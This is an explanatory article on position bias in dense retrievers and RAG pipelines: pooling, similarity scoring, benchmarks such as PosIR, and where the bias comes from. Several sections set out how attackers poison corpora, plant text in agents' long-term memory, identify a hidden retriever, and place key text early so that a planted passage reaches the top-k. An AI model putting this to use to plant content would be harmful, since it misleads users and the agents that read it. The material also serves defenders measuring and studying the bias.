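# Positional bias in dense retrievers and its use to push chosen passages into the top results

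## How a dense retriever decides which passages reach the top-k

A dense retriever is a search model that turns a query and each passage in a collection into a single vector (a long list of numbers), called an embedding, and ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Dense retrievers are used in web search, database search, food-delivery apps, and chat assistants that look things up before they answer. These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the retriever selects a few passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Only the k highest-scoring passages, the top-k, go on to the user or the language model, so if k is 10, the passage ranked eleventh is left out.

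People who benefit from having a passage in the top-k have a reason to edit it until it gets there. They can often succeed because many collections accept text from outsiders, and because dense retrievers tend to favour passages whose relevant text is near the beginning, as Yu, Han and Park (2026) recount in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*. Position bias is a change in a passage's score caused only by where the relevant text appears in the passage.

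### From text to a ranked list

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, nowadays a transformer network, then computes one vector per token. Its attention mechanism mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". A passage of 200 tokens therefore has 200 vectors, which a pooling rule reduces to the single vector that the retriever uses.

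Mean pooling averages the token vectors: e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n. First-token pooling puts a special token before the text and keeps only that token's vector, which training is meant to turn into a summary of the text. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. This suits encoders built from text generators, in which each token takes in only what precedes it, so only the final token can take in the whole passage. The Qwen and Jina embedding models in *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) use last-token pooling.

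Each pooling rule has a weakness. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight however little it contributes, which can dilute a decisive sentence, and it did worse than first-token pooling on short texts in tests by Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) in *LMK > CLS*. First-token pooling relies on a single position and often does badly on long texts. How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) reports that using a special end-of-text token put the right result first for 18.1% of queries, compared with 3.0% for the last ordinary word and 2.1% for the average. The paper suggests that the last word ties the vector to whatever field or punctuation mark ends the record, and that averaging mixes the informative fields with boilerplate. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference in *EmbeddingGemma*,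 their report on a small Google model, where mean pooling averaged 53.6 across the task types of a multilingual benchmark and three alternatives scored between 52.6 and 53.1. The Uber Eats gap probably reflects one backbone and its structured inputs more than pooling in general.

Comparing two texts takes little compute when each is a single vector. The dot product q·p multiplies the query and passage vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that by the lengths of both vectors, cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q| |p|), so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. Many systems scale all embeddings to length 1 beforehand, which makes the two measures equal. Without that scaling, a positive dot product also grows with the lengths of the vectors.

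The rest is sorting. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, write the ranking as

ranking(q) = all passages p in the collection, in descending order of Sim(R(q), R(p)),

where R is the retriever's encoder and Sim the similarity, and the system keeps the first k entries. Very large collections use an approximate index that compares the query with only a fraction of the stored vectors, so the passages it returns are very likely, though not certainly, the true top k. Nothing in this step checks whether a passage is true or answers the question. There is usually no absolute pass mark either. The bar is the score of whichever passage stands k-th for that query, and it may be low if the collection has little on the subject.

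*Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) describes one pipeline in full detail. The pipeline searches 5,183 scientific documents, using 300 scientific claims as queries. It receives each document as its title, a line break, and its body, and the title comes first only because the input was assembled in that order. BGE-M3, a widely used open model, uses first-token pooling to encode this text as a vector of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. The score is the dot product of the query and document vectors, and document identifiers break exact ties.

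Their measure of quality is nDCG@10, which recurs throughout the retrieval literature. It adds up the relevance of the first ten results, discounted by rank,

DCG@10 = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + … + r₁₀/log₂11,

and divides the sum by the value that an ideal ordering would reach. If a query has a single relevant passage, rank 1 earns 1.0, rank 2 earns 0.631, rank 10 earns 0.289 and rank 11 nothing. BGE-M3 averaged 0.641. The measure has a blind spot that matters for manipulation. When a planted passage (one that somebody adds or edits so that it will be retrieved) takes first place and pushes the right answer to second, the query loses 0.369. When it slips in at rank 5 below a right answer at rank 1, the query loses nothing, although the language model still receives the planted text.

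### What counts as the beginning of a passage

Encoders limit how many tokens they accept. Among the eight base models that Yu and colleagues trained, the limit ranges from 512 tokens (BERT-base, from 2018) to about 32,000 (Qwen3-0.6B). Software usually cuts off any text past the limit, so the end of an overlong document has no effect on the embedding. To avoid this, and to give the language model shorter text, engineers split documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately. A "passage" in a dense retriever's index is normally one of these chunks.

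Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, describes the usual methods of chunking. Fixed-size chunking cuts the text after a set number of tokens, even in mid-sentence. Sliding windows do the same but overlap neighbouring chunks. Semantic chunking cuts where the topic seems to change, for instance where the similarity between consecutive sentences drops. Parent-child schemes match the query against small chunks but pass the larger surrounding section to the language model, so the model reads more text than the retriever ranked.

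Chunking changes how early a sentence appears in the text being scored. The largest chunk setting in *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) splits documents into 128-word windows that overlap by half. A sentence that starts at word 100 of a document is late in the first window, at word 36 of the second, and absent from the third. If early text counts for more, the sentence has more influence in the second window, and that window is the one that competes for the top-k. A person who controls a document controls the order of its sentences but not necessarily where the chunks begin, except that the top of the document opens the first chunk under any of these methods.

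There is no settled best way to chunk documents. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared thirty-six strategies over six domains and five embedding models. Groups of whole paragraphs reached a mean nDCG@5 of about 0.46, against less than 0.25 for fixed character windows. But *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), which cites those figures, also lists contrary results. One group found the benefits of semantic chunking inconsistent and not worth the computation, and another traced such gains mainly to artificial test documents made by joining unrelated texts. The paper also lists evidence that larger chunks help some embedding models and hurt others. Measurements of position bias are therefore likely to change with the chunking scheme.

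### How training sets the scores, and the alternatives to a single vector

The encoder acquires its sense of closeness from contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that matches it, and the loss for one example, in its basic form, is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, each s⁻ is the similarity between the query and a passage that does not match, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the contrast. Lowering the loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Most of the non-matching passages are simply the partners of other queries in the same batch. Trainers add "hard negatives", wrong passages that look right: Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, used fourteen per query. The raw material matters too. Google gave EmbeddingGemma a first round of training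 that drew on billions of title-and-body pairs from websites. Any property that distinguishes matches from non-matches in such data can lower the loss, whether or not it has to do with answering a question.

BM25, the classical alternative to dense retrieval, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. In 2020, Dense Passage Retrieval showed that embeddings could beat BM25 at finding answers to open-domain questions, as *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) recounts. BM25 still catches exact keyword matches that embeddings sometimes miss, so many systems run both and merge the results.

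Late-interaction models, of which ColBERT was the first, skip pooling and store a vector for every token, which makes the index much larger. Their scoring method, MaxSim, finds the most similar passage token for each query token and adds up those similarities. One strong match can count in full however much unrelated text surrounds it. In a comparison by Abdallah and colleagues on BEIR, a collection of fifteen retrieval datasets, the best small single-vector model averages 56.20 (nDCG@10 times 100) and the best small late-interaction model before theirs averages 57.22. Their own model, which adds the two kinds of score together, averages 59.79.

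A reranker is a slower model that takes the query and one passage together and scores the pair. The most common design, the cross-encoder, applies attention across both texts at once. This makes it accurate, but it can't compute scores until the query arrives, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes the computation as impractical for searching a large collection. It therefore reorders a shortlist from a first-stage retriever. When Tatar and Şener sent BGE-M3's top 50 results to two commercial relevance-scoring services, nDCG@10 rose from 0.641 to 0.754 with one and 0.780 with the other. A shortlist of 100 contained more of the right documents but changed the final quality so little that the confidence intervals for the change all included zero. Neither service could recover a document missing from the shortlist, so a reranker can demote a planted passage but can't bring back a good one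 that planted passages have crowded out of the first stage.

### A toy passage with two directions

A drawing on paper is enough to see how weight, repetition and length act on a cosine. Take a passage of five equally long sentences, one close to the query and four about something else. Let the query-like text point along one axis and the unrelated text along another at a right angle to it. If a is the weighted amount of query-like text and b the weighted amount of unrelated text, then

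cosine = a / √(a² + b²).

Suppose the k-th passage for this query scores 0.5.

| Passage | a | b | Cosine | In the top-k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query-like sentence, four unrelated, equal weights | 1 | 4 | 0.243 | no |
| Same text, encoder counts the query-like sentence double | 2 | 4 | 0.447 | no |
| Same text, encoder counts it triple | 3 | 4 | 0.600 | yes |
| Equal weights, query-like sentence written three times | 3 | 4 | 0.600 | yes |
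| Equal weights, unrelated text cut to one sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | yes |

The score depends only on the ratio of a to b, which must exceed 1/√3 (about 0.58) for the score to pass a threshold of 0.5. Cutting the unrelated text from four sentences to two again gives a score of 0.447, slightly below the threshold.

Position affects a passage's score through the weights the encoder gives its sentences. If an encoder gives the opening sentence triple weight regardless of its topic, a passage that opens with the query-like sentence has a = 3 and b = 4, and scores 0.600. Moving that sentence to the end gives the triple weight to an unrelated sentence, so a = 1, b = 6, and the score drops to 0.164, even though the passage contains the same words. The table also shows that tripling a sentence's weight gives exactly the same score as including it three times. A test that copies the query into a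 passage, puts the copy at the top and shortens the rest in a single edit therefore cannot determine which of the three changes affected the score.

The toy model leaves out a good deal, most importantly attention. In an actual encoder, each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so there are no separate vectors a and b to add, and a third copy of a sentence may contribute less than the first. The toy model also assumes that all unrelated text points in one direction, which is seldom true. If the four unrelated sentences were about different things, with vectors at right angles to each other, the sum of those vectors would have length 2 instead of 4, and the unedited passage would already score 0.447. The toy model is useful for predicting whether an edit should raise or lower a score, but not by how much.

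### Who can write to the collection, and what they know

Corpus poisoning means adding planted passages to a collection that a retriever searches. It rarely requires a break-in. *Architecture Matters* (2026) lists the ordinary routes: editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared repository, or compromising a source the collection draws from. Attackers can also use crawled web pages and customer reviews. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), search libraries such as FAISS don't track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to provide those controls.

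*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, treats insert-only access as the realistic case, meaning the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can add one document per target question and has no control over existing ones, and it leaves open whether a given deployment would allow even that. This caveat applies to the whole literature, since a company that indexes only its own reviewed manuals has a much smaller problem than one that indexes the web.

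Attackers can also plant text in the long-term memory of AI agents, which is a newer target. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that store notes from web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs and retrieve them in later sessions as trusted knowledge. An outsider without direct access to the memory can still place text where the agent will come across it. The agent may save the text because it contains an instruction to do so, or because the agent's standing instructions are to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also save the text when it summarizes a long session or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. The paper's attacks on two agent systems succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.

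Besides write access, an attacker needs knowledge, first of all about the queries. Many experiments assume the attacker knows the exact question. This is a generous assumption, though the likely wordings are not hard to guess for questions about a popular product or a company's refund policy. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks that assume less. Some work from a sample of likely queries about a concept, some generate plausible queries by simulating different users, and some search for one passage that is retrieved for as many unseen queries as possible.

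Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With black-box access, an attacker sees only what the system returns. With white-box access, he has the retriever's parameters and can calculate which changes to a passage raise its score. Researchers call the cases in between gray-box, for instance when an attacker optimises a passage on a similar public model and hopes it also works on the target. Keeping the model's name secret offers limited protection. Garra and colleagues tried to identify 53 retrievers using only queries. Their simulated attacker had access to just 19 of them and was supposed to answer "unknown" for the others. It succeeded every time with full rankings, in 94.3% of attempts with an unordered list of the top three passages, and in 92.5% with only the language model's answers. A determined black-box attacker can therefore identify the retriever in many deployed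 systems and, if its weights are public, download it to gain white-box access.

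## Measuring whether a retriever favours early text

The operators of a retriever can measure its position bias, and so can an attacker who has identified and downloaded it. They first need a few hundred queries, each paired with a passage in which a single sentence, called the evidence, answers the query.

### Moving the evidence

The most direct test moves the evidence within a passage and changes nothing else. For a passage of ten sentences, one of which is the evidence, the tester makes five versions, with the evidence in first, third, fifth, eighth and last place and the other nine sentences in their original order. The retriever embeds each version with the same settings as in the live system, and the tester records its similarity to the query. All five versions contain the same words, so any difference between their scores comes from the order. The tester then puts the versions into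 the collection one at a time and records the rank of each, because a lower score only matters to users if it lowers the passage's rank.

The evidence sentence has to make sense by itself. If "It opened in 1889" moves to the top of the passage, readers can't tell what "it" refers to, and a drop in score might reflect that instead of the new position. Moving an irrelevant sentence instead gives a rough idea of how much the score changes when the text flows less well. The passage must also fit within the retriever's token limit, or the retriever will cut off evidence placed at the end and the score will reflect truncation.

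*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) uses the shortest form of this test, with two versions of each document, one that has the evidence sentence at the start and one that has it at the end. For each pair, d is the score with the evidence first minus the score with the evidence last. The paper condenses these differences into a paired t-statistic,

t = mean(d) / ( sd(d) / √n ),

where sd(d) is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of pairs. A high positive value indicates a preference for early evidence. But t grows with the number of pairs. If the mean difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.10, 250 pairs give t = 3.2 and 1,000 pairs give t = 6.3, though the retriever is exactly as biased in both cases. The statistic shows how sure one can be that a preference exists, and the mean difference shows how large it is, so a tester should report both.

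Comparing only the two ends can also miss a bias. Some of the retrievers that Yu and colleagues trained did best when the evidence was near the middle, and a retriever like that could give about the same score whether the evidence came first or last.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, apply the same idea to longer documents made of several segments. They permute the segments to compare how well the embedding reflects a segment in different positions. The embeddings over-represented both early segments and segments in English and other languages with plenty of training data, so tests on mixed-language documents have to vary language and position separately.

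### Inserting and removing text

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) tested encoders without queries. They altered a document in one place, embedded it again, and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. The lower the similarity, the more the embedding depends on the altered part of the document.

The inserted text was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the document's length, placed at the beginning, middle or end. The removals deleted 10%, 25% or 50% of the sentences from one of the same three places. The documents were medical abstracts, Paul Graham's essays, Amazon reviews, formal arguments and Reddit posts, with 200 texts from each source. The paper names seven models and groups six of them by how they encode word order. Absolute encoding adds a vector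 for the token's position to the token's vector. Rotary encoding rotates the token's vector by an angle that depends on its position. ALiBi leaves the token vectors unchanged and adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them.

Similarity to the original after an insertion equal to 20% of the text was as follows.

| Position encoding | Inserted at the beginning | Inserted at the end | Relative difference |
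|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 | 0.963 | 8.1% |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 | 15.4% |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 | 1.8% |

Removing sentences had a similar but milder effect. Median similarity was 10.6% lower after deleting the first half of the sentences than after deleting the last half. The effects of deleting from the middle and from the end did not differ significantly.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the paper gives the number of models as eight but names seven, and 20% isn't among the insertion sizes it lists. Truncation is a bigger worry. When a text exceeded a model's limit, Lee and colleagues cut the excess from the end. Three of the seven models accept only 512 tokens, and Graham's essays run from 400 to 70,000 words. If a text already fills the limit, the software cuts off whatever the tester adds at the end, so the embedding stays the same and the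 similarity must be 1. The absolute and rotary groups each include a 512-token model and the ALiBi group has none, which may explain part of ALiBi's apparent advantage.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They embedded every sentence of a document separately and then looked for the weights that best rebuild the document's embedding from those of its sentences:

e(document) ≈ w₁·e(sentence 1) + w₂·e(sentence 2) + … + wₙ·e(sentence n).

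The fit explained 87.6% of the variance on average, so the weights are a fair guide to how much each sentence contributes. Earlier sentences had larger weights, but people tend to put important things first, so an encoder that weighted sentences only by importance would show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences, embedded the shuffled documents and fitted the weights again. The first sentence still tended to receive more weight, even though the order was now random.

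In shuffled documents of 5 to 15 sentences, the correlation between a sentence's position and its weight was about −0.20 for absolute and rotary encoding and −0.12 for ALiBi. Most of these documents should be short enough to avoid truncation. A correlation of −0.20 is a real but modest effect, with position accounting for about 4% of the variation in weights. For documents of around 50 sentences, the correlation was close to zero, though a linear correlation would barely reflect an advantage confined to the first sentence or two.

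None of these measurements involves a ranking. A 2% shift in an embedding can push a passage out of the top-k, while a 15% shift can have no effect on its rank if the direction is unrelated to the queries people ask.

### Sorting queries by where the answer stands

A tester can group a benchmark's queries by where the evidence appears in the passage and compare nDCG@10 between the groups. SQuAD-PosQ does this with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that records where each answer starts. FineWeb-PosQ extends the test to longer web text. In the study that introduced both datasets, dense retrievers and late-interaction models lost 15.6% on average when the relevant text came late in the passage. BM25 and rerankers were more robust.

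Late-interaction models score with MaxSim, which counts a matching token in full wherever it stands, so any real position bias must already be in the token vectors. The models might instead only appear biased because questions about late text are harder. Sorting queries by where their evidence appears puts different questions about different passages in each group, and people and language models may well ask about finer details when they ask about the end of a text.

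BM25 is a useful control because it scores passages from word counts, so reordering a passage's sentences leaves its score unchanged. If BM25's results vary between position groups, the variation must come from the questions and passages in those groups, or from chance. A dense retriever's decline is evidence of position bias to the extent that it exceeds BM25's on the same queries. The control is imperfect because a question can be hard for an embedding but easy for word matching.

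The same study introduced the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), which reduces the scores of all the position groups to one number:

PSI = 1 − (score of the worst group) / (score of the best group).

If a retriever scores an nDCG@10 of 0.80 when the evidence is at the beginning of the text, 0.72 when it is in the middle and 0.60 when it is at the end, its PSI is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. This means its worst score is 25% lower than its best. A PSI of 0 means the score is the same for all positions.

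The index has no sign, so 0.25 could equally describe a retriever that favours late text. It also depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, whose scores are the most likely to be extreme by luck. Even a retriever with no position bias would get a PSI above 0 from chance differences between groups, and using more groups with fewer queries in each would tend to raise it further.

### Separating position from length

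Sorting by where the answer starts also mixes the effect of position with the effect of passage length. An answer that begins 400 words into a passage can only come from a passage of more than 400 words, so the later groups contain longer passages. A retriever that performs poorly on long text will therefore seem to favour early text.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, built a benchmark to separate the effect of the evidence's position from that of document length. It sorts queries into four groups by the length of the document that answers them: up to 512 tokens, up to 1,024, up to 1,536 and up to 2,048. It then divides each group into twenty by the evidence's relative position, so that results for evidence 90% of the way through a long document are compared only with results for evidence elsewhere in documents of about the same length. SQuAD's passages average 117 words, which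 limits this kind of comparison, and are all in English. PosIR covers 31 domains in ten languages. Zeng and colleagues drew the English and Chinese documents from existing collections and used a language model to translate the English ones into the other eight languages.

Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, to write queries about a randomly chosen part of each document and then locate the span that answers each one. They dropped a query if the model could not find a single unambiguous span. Next, two rerankers scored the document with and without the span. The researchers kept a query only if both rerankers scored the intact document higher and a language model then agreed and rated that document highly relevant. They also searched the collection for other documents that might answer the query, and removed any that a reranker scored above the intended one. They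 checked 500 English examples by hand.

They tested ten embedding models on the benchmark. The average PSI rose with document length, from 0.18 for the shortest documents to 0.32, 0.39 and then 0.41 for the longest. The models differed widely, as this selection shows (nDCG@10 is multiplied by 100).

| Model | Pooling | nDCG@10, up to 512 tokens | nDCG@10, 1,536 to 2,048 tokens | PSI, up to 512 tokens | PSI, 1,536 to 2,048 tokens |
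|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | first token | 61.28 | 32.01 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| bge-m3 | first token | 57.16 | 29.72 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | last token | 72.68 | 53.87 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | last token | 74.71 | 54.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | mean | 75.76 | 52.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | mean, after an extra attention layer | 70.48 | 16.27 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

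A PSI of 0.62 for gte-multilingual-base means that, in long documents, the model's average score at its worst position was 38% of its average score at its best. For inf-retriever-v1, that ratio was 82%. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between PSI and a model's size, vector length, type of attention or pooling rule, but they could have missed a moderate link because they compared ten models that differed in many ways at once.

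Most of the models did worse as the evidence moved towards the end of the document, but NV-Embed-v2 did better. To see which tokens mattered, Zeng and colleagues took 3,131 long English documents with the evidence near the middle and calculated how strongly the similarity to the query would respond to a small change in each token. The response peaked sharply at the very beginning for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, while for NV-Embed-v2 it stayed low through the first fifth of the document and rose from the midpoint to the end. They present this as a correlation, not a proven cause, because they did not intervene on the tokens. Still, the results suggest that not every dense retriever favours the opening, and an attacker who put the key text of a long planted passage at the top would be placing it where NV-Embed-v2 gives it the least weight.

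The bias grows with passage length, which is a reason to measure it on passages as long as those in the index. A system with 300-token chunks falls in the length range where the average PSI was 0.18. A system that embeds 2,000-token documents whole does much worse on both PSI and ranking quality.

### How the numbers mislead

A retriever can have a low PSI and still retrieve poorly. One that scores 0.10 at every position has a PSI of 0, while one that scores between 0.72 and 0.90 has a PSI of 0.20 despite being far better at every position. Similarly, in PosIR, bge-m3's PSI falls from 0.49 to 0.44 between the third and fourth length groups while its nDCG@10 drops from 35.13 to 29.72. Zeng and colleagues attribute such cases to a general failure to encode long documents, which lowers scores at all positions together. Yu and colleagues guard against misreading a low PSI by reporting mean nDCG@10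 beside it.

When non-English queries were used to search English documents, the average PSI was somewhat lower, from 0.16 for the shortest documents to 0.37 for the longest. Zeng and colleagues offer a related explanation, suspecting that weaker performance narrowed the gaps between scores. That can only partly explain the drop, because PSI is a ratio and doesn't change if every position loses, say, a fifth of its score. It falls only when the best positions lose proportionally more than the worst.

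The number of queries also limits how many position groups a test can use. PosIR has 1,360 queries on average for each combination of language and domain. Dividing them evenly among four lengths and twenty positions leaves 17 per group, so a single query whose answer drops from first place to below tenth lowers its group's mean score by about 0.06. A company that tests a retriever with a similar number of queries on its own documents would do better with three or four position groups than with twenty.

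A benchmark can miss position bias when a retriever can match a question to several parts of a document. Suppose a report states its main finding in the summary and again on the last page, and the benchmark records only the last page as evidence. A retriever that ignores everything after the summary will still find the report, and the benchmark will count this as a success in retrieving late evidence. PosIR's rule of one unambiguous span addresses this problem, as does the deletion test, though Zeng and colleagues note that deleting a span also breaks the flow of the text, which may itself lower the score. Even with these measures, a retriever may find a document by its subject, which the opening usually names, as do most queries. If only one document in the collection deals with that subject, the opening is enough to retrieve it, wherever the answer appears. Position bias therefore shows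 most clearly when the collection contains several documents on the same subject and only one has the answer.

In some benchmarks, nearly all the evidence comes early. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that rank long documents with a crude baseline, the same kind of model given only the first 512 tokens. On three widely used sets of tests (MS MARCO, TREC DL and Robust04), no long-document model beat the truncated one by more than 5% on average. Most of these models are rerankers, but the finding is about the benchmarks, so it applies to anyone who uses them.

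An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), gives the reason. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web pages with questions from the Bing search engine, 85.9% of the relevant passages start within the first 477 tokens of their document. The documents average about 1,400 tokens, so only about a third of the passages would start there if they were spread evenly. The 85.9% figure is an estimate based on approximate matching of passages to documents, which succeeded for about 85% of them, but the figure is 83.8% in a separate dataset where crowd workers marked the relevant text. Boytsov and colleagues later found the same early skew in six collections from BEIR, which people usually consider a short-document benchmark.

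A good score on such a benchmark reveals little about whether a retriever uses the rest of a document. General leaderboards have a similar weakness. The ranking of the ten models on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark, agreed fairly well with their ranking on PosIR's shortest documents (a rank correlation of 0.73). For the longest documents the correlation was 0.39, which with ten models is not statistically distinguishable from zero. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the best MMTEB score of the ten, 75.66, but scored only 27.65 on the longest documents. The truncation baseline is a quick check for any test set. If cutting every document to its opening barely changes the results, the test set can't show whether the retriever uses what comes later.

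Boytsov and colleagues built MS MARCO FarRelevant, a test in which each document contains exactly one relevant passage, and that passage never starts within the first 512 tokens. Truncated models performed at roughly the level of random ordering because the relevant passage was cut off. Many models that accept long documents did no better, including RankGPT rerankers using commercial language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models that score each chunk separately and keep the best score held up well without further training. Most of the others outperformed them, by 13% to 28%, only after training on this kind of document.

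These results qualify the finding from SQuAD-PosQ and FineWeb-PosQ that rerankers are robust to position. A reranker may handle evidence at the end of a passage but still fail on a document several times as long, especially if most of its training documents had answers near the top. Anyone relying on a reranker to correct a dense retriever's position bias should therefore run the evidence-moving test on the reranker too, using texts as long as those it will receive.

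## Where the preference for early text comes from

The preference for early text has two main explanations. If the transformer's architecture produces it, engineers have to change the design or correct the model's attention. If the model learns it from training examples whose answers mostly come early, further training on examples with more evenly spread answers may be enough. Both explanations have supporting evidence, but experiments that change the training data suggest that the data largely determine which part of a passage a dense retriever favours.

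### Attention that concentrates on the opening

In each layer of an encoder, every token has attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each token in the text. With first-token pooling, the weights of the special first token matter most, because that token's final vector is the embedding. Schuhmacher and colleagues examined these weights in gte-multilingual-base, the model with a PSI of 0.62 on PosIR's longest documents. They joined three Wikipedia articles into one document and added up the weights over blocks of 128 tokens. The opening block received more attention than any other.

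The embeddings also favored early text. In documents made of three German articles, the document's cosine similarity to an article averaged 0.94 when the article came first and 0.43 when it came second or third. In English, the averages were 0.75 for the first article, 0.70 for the second and 0.64 for the third. The architecture was the same for both languages, so it can't explain why the gap was much larger in German. A more likely reason is what the model learned from its training text in each language.

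Evening out the pooling token's attention makes these embeddings more balanced, so at least part of the bias in this model comes through the attention. This doesn't explain why the attention is uneven. The model computes its attention weights from learned parameters, which skewed training data could have shaped. Schuhmacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the attention only partly matched the embeddings. They found a similar preference in jina-v3, which uses mean pooling and so has no pooling token. The similarity between its embedding and a German article fell from 0.86 when the article came first to 0.36 when it came third. In jina-v3, the token vectors themselves varied by position, and those of later articles differed more from the vectors the model computed for the same article on its own.

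### Causal attention and the first token

Text generators use causal attention, in which each token takes information only from itself and the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that stacking layers of causal attention favours the start of the text. Early tokens influence later ones both directly and through every token in between, and each extra layer adds more indirect routes.

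Three tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The third token's vector then draws on the original three in these shares:

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |

The first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The theorem also covers unequal attention, provided the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds. After t layers, the share of any later token j is at most

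C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for tokens further along.

Position encodings counteract the preference for early text. ALiBi, for example, reduces attention to distant tokens. Wu and colleagues calculate that with ALiBi, after t layers, a token draws most on the text about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens before it, where m is the strength of the reduction. If m is 0.1, that distance is about 114 tokens after 12 layers and 228 after 24, so adding layers still moves the emphasis towards the start.

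They also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label in a sequence of eight labelled items. The answer's position was random in training, yet the networks did better when the answer came early, and the gap was wider in deeper networks. The architecture can therefore produce a preference for early positions even when the training data has none, at least in a toy network.

Real transformers have a part that the proof leaves out. Residual connections carry each token's old vector past the attention step and add it to the result. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include them by writing each layer as

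R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A is the attention step, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the weight of attention in that layer. The first token takes over completely only if the λ values of all the layers add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, later tokens keep a share however deep the model is. At realistic depths, the language models they studied mostly had U-shaped profiles, in which the beginning and the most recent text had more influence than the middle. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this version came much closer to the measured influence of each token than the attention-only version did (an average distance of 0.09, compared with 0.62).

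They measured influence on the final token, whose vector is the one last-token pooling uses. We would therefore expect, from the architecture alone, that a retriever built from a text generator would emphasise both ends of a passage.

Yu and colleagues raise a harder objection to the causal account, which is that many dense retrievers don't use causal attention. BERT and gte-multilingual-base read in both directions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, yet they also favour early text. Rerankers complicate the architectural account further, because they are transformers too but proved robust in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), the study behind SQuAD-PosQ and FineWeb-PosQ. A reranker can attend to the sentence that matches the query, but an embedding model has to compress the passage before any query arrives, so it keeps what was usually useful in training.

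### How the skew enters during training

Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, followed one model through three stages of training. They adapted T5-base, a Google encoder-decoder model, to accept 2,048 tokens and turn a document into one embedding.

In the first stage, the model learned to fill short gaps in 8 billion tokens of MS MARCO documents. It filled them about equally well in all ten parts of a document. A whole document's embedding was also about equally similar to the embedding of each part, so there was no preference for early text yet.

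The preference appeared in the second stage, contrastive training without human labels. Each matching pair was two random excerpts from one document, each covering 10% to 50% of it. Afterwards, the similarity between a document and its parts tended to fall from the beginning onwards, even though the excerpts came from random places. This happened whether the embedding came from the decoder or from averaging token vectors. Coelho and colleagues suspect the preference comes from web writing, where early paragraphs often represent the whole text best. An encoder that relies on those paragraphs would then match other excerpts well. They did not test this on documents written differently, and some interaction between the architecture and the contrastive task remains possible.

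The third stage was fine-tuning on MS MARCO's queries and documents. For 1,130 queries, Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced points in its document and searched the collection again each time. Results were better than with the unedited documents when the passage came first, and worse when it was anywhere else. More fine-tuning widened the difference. RepLLaMA-7B, a much larger retriever that other researchers had fine-tuned on MS MARCO, showed the same pattern.

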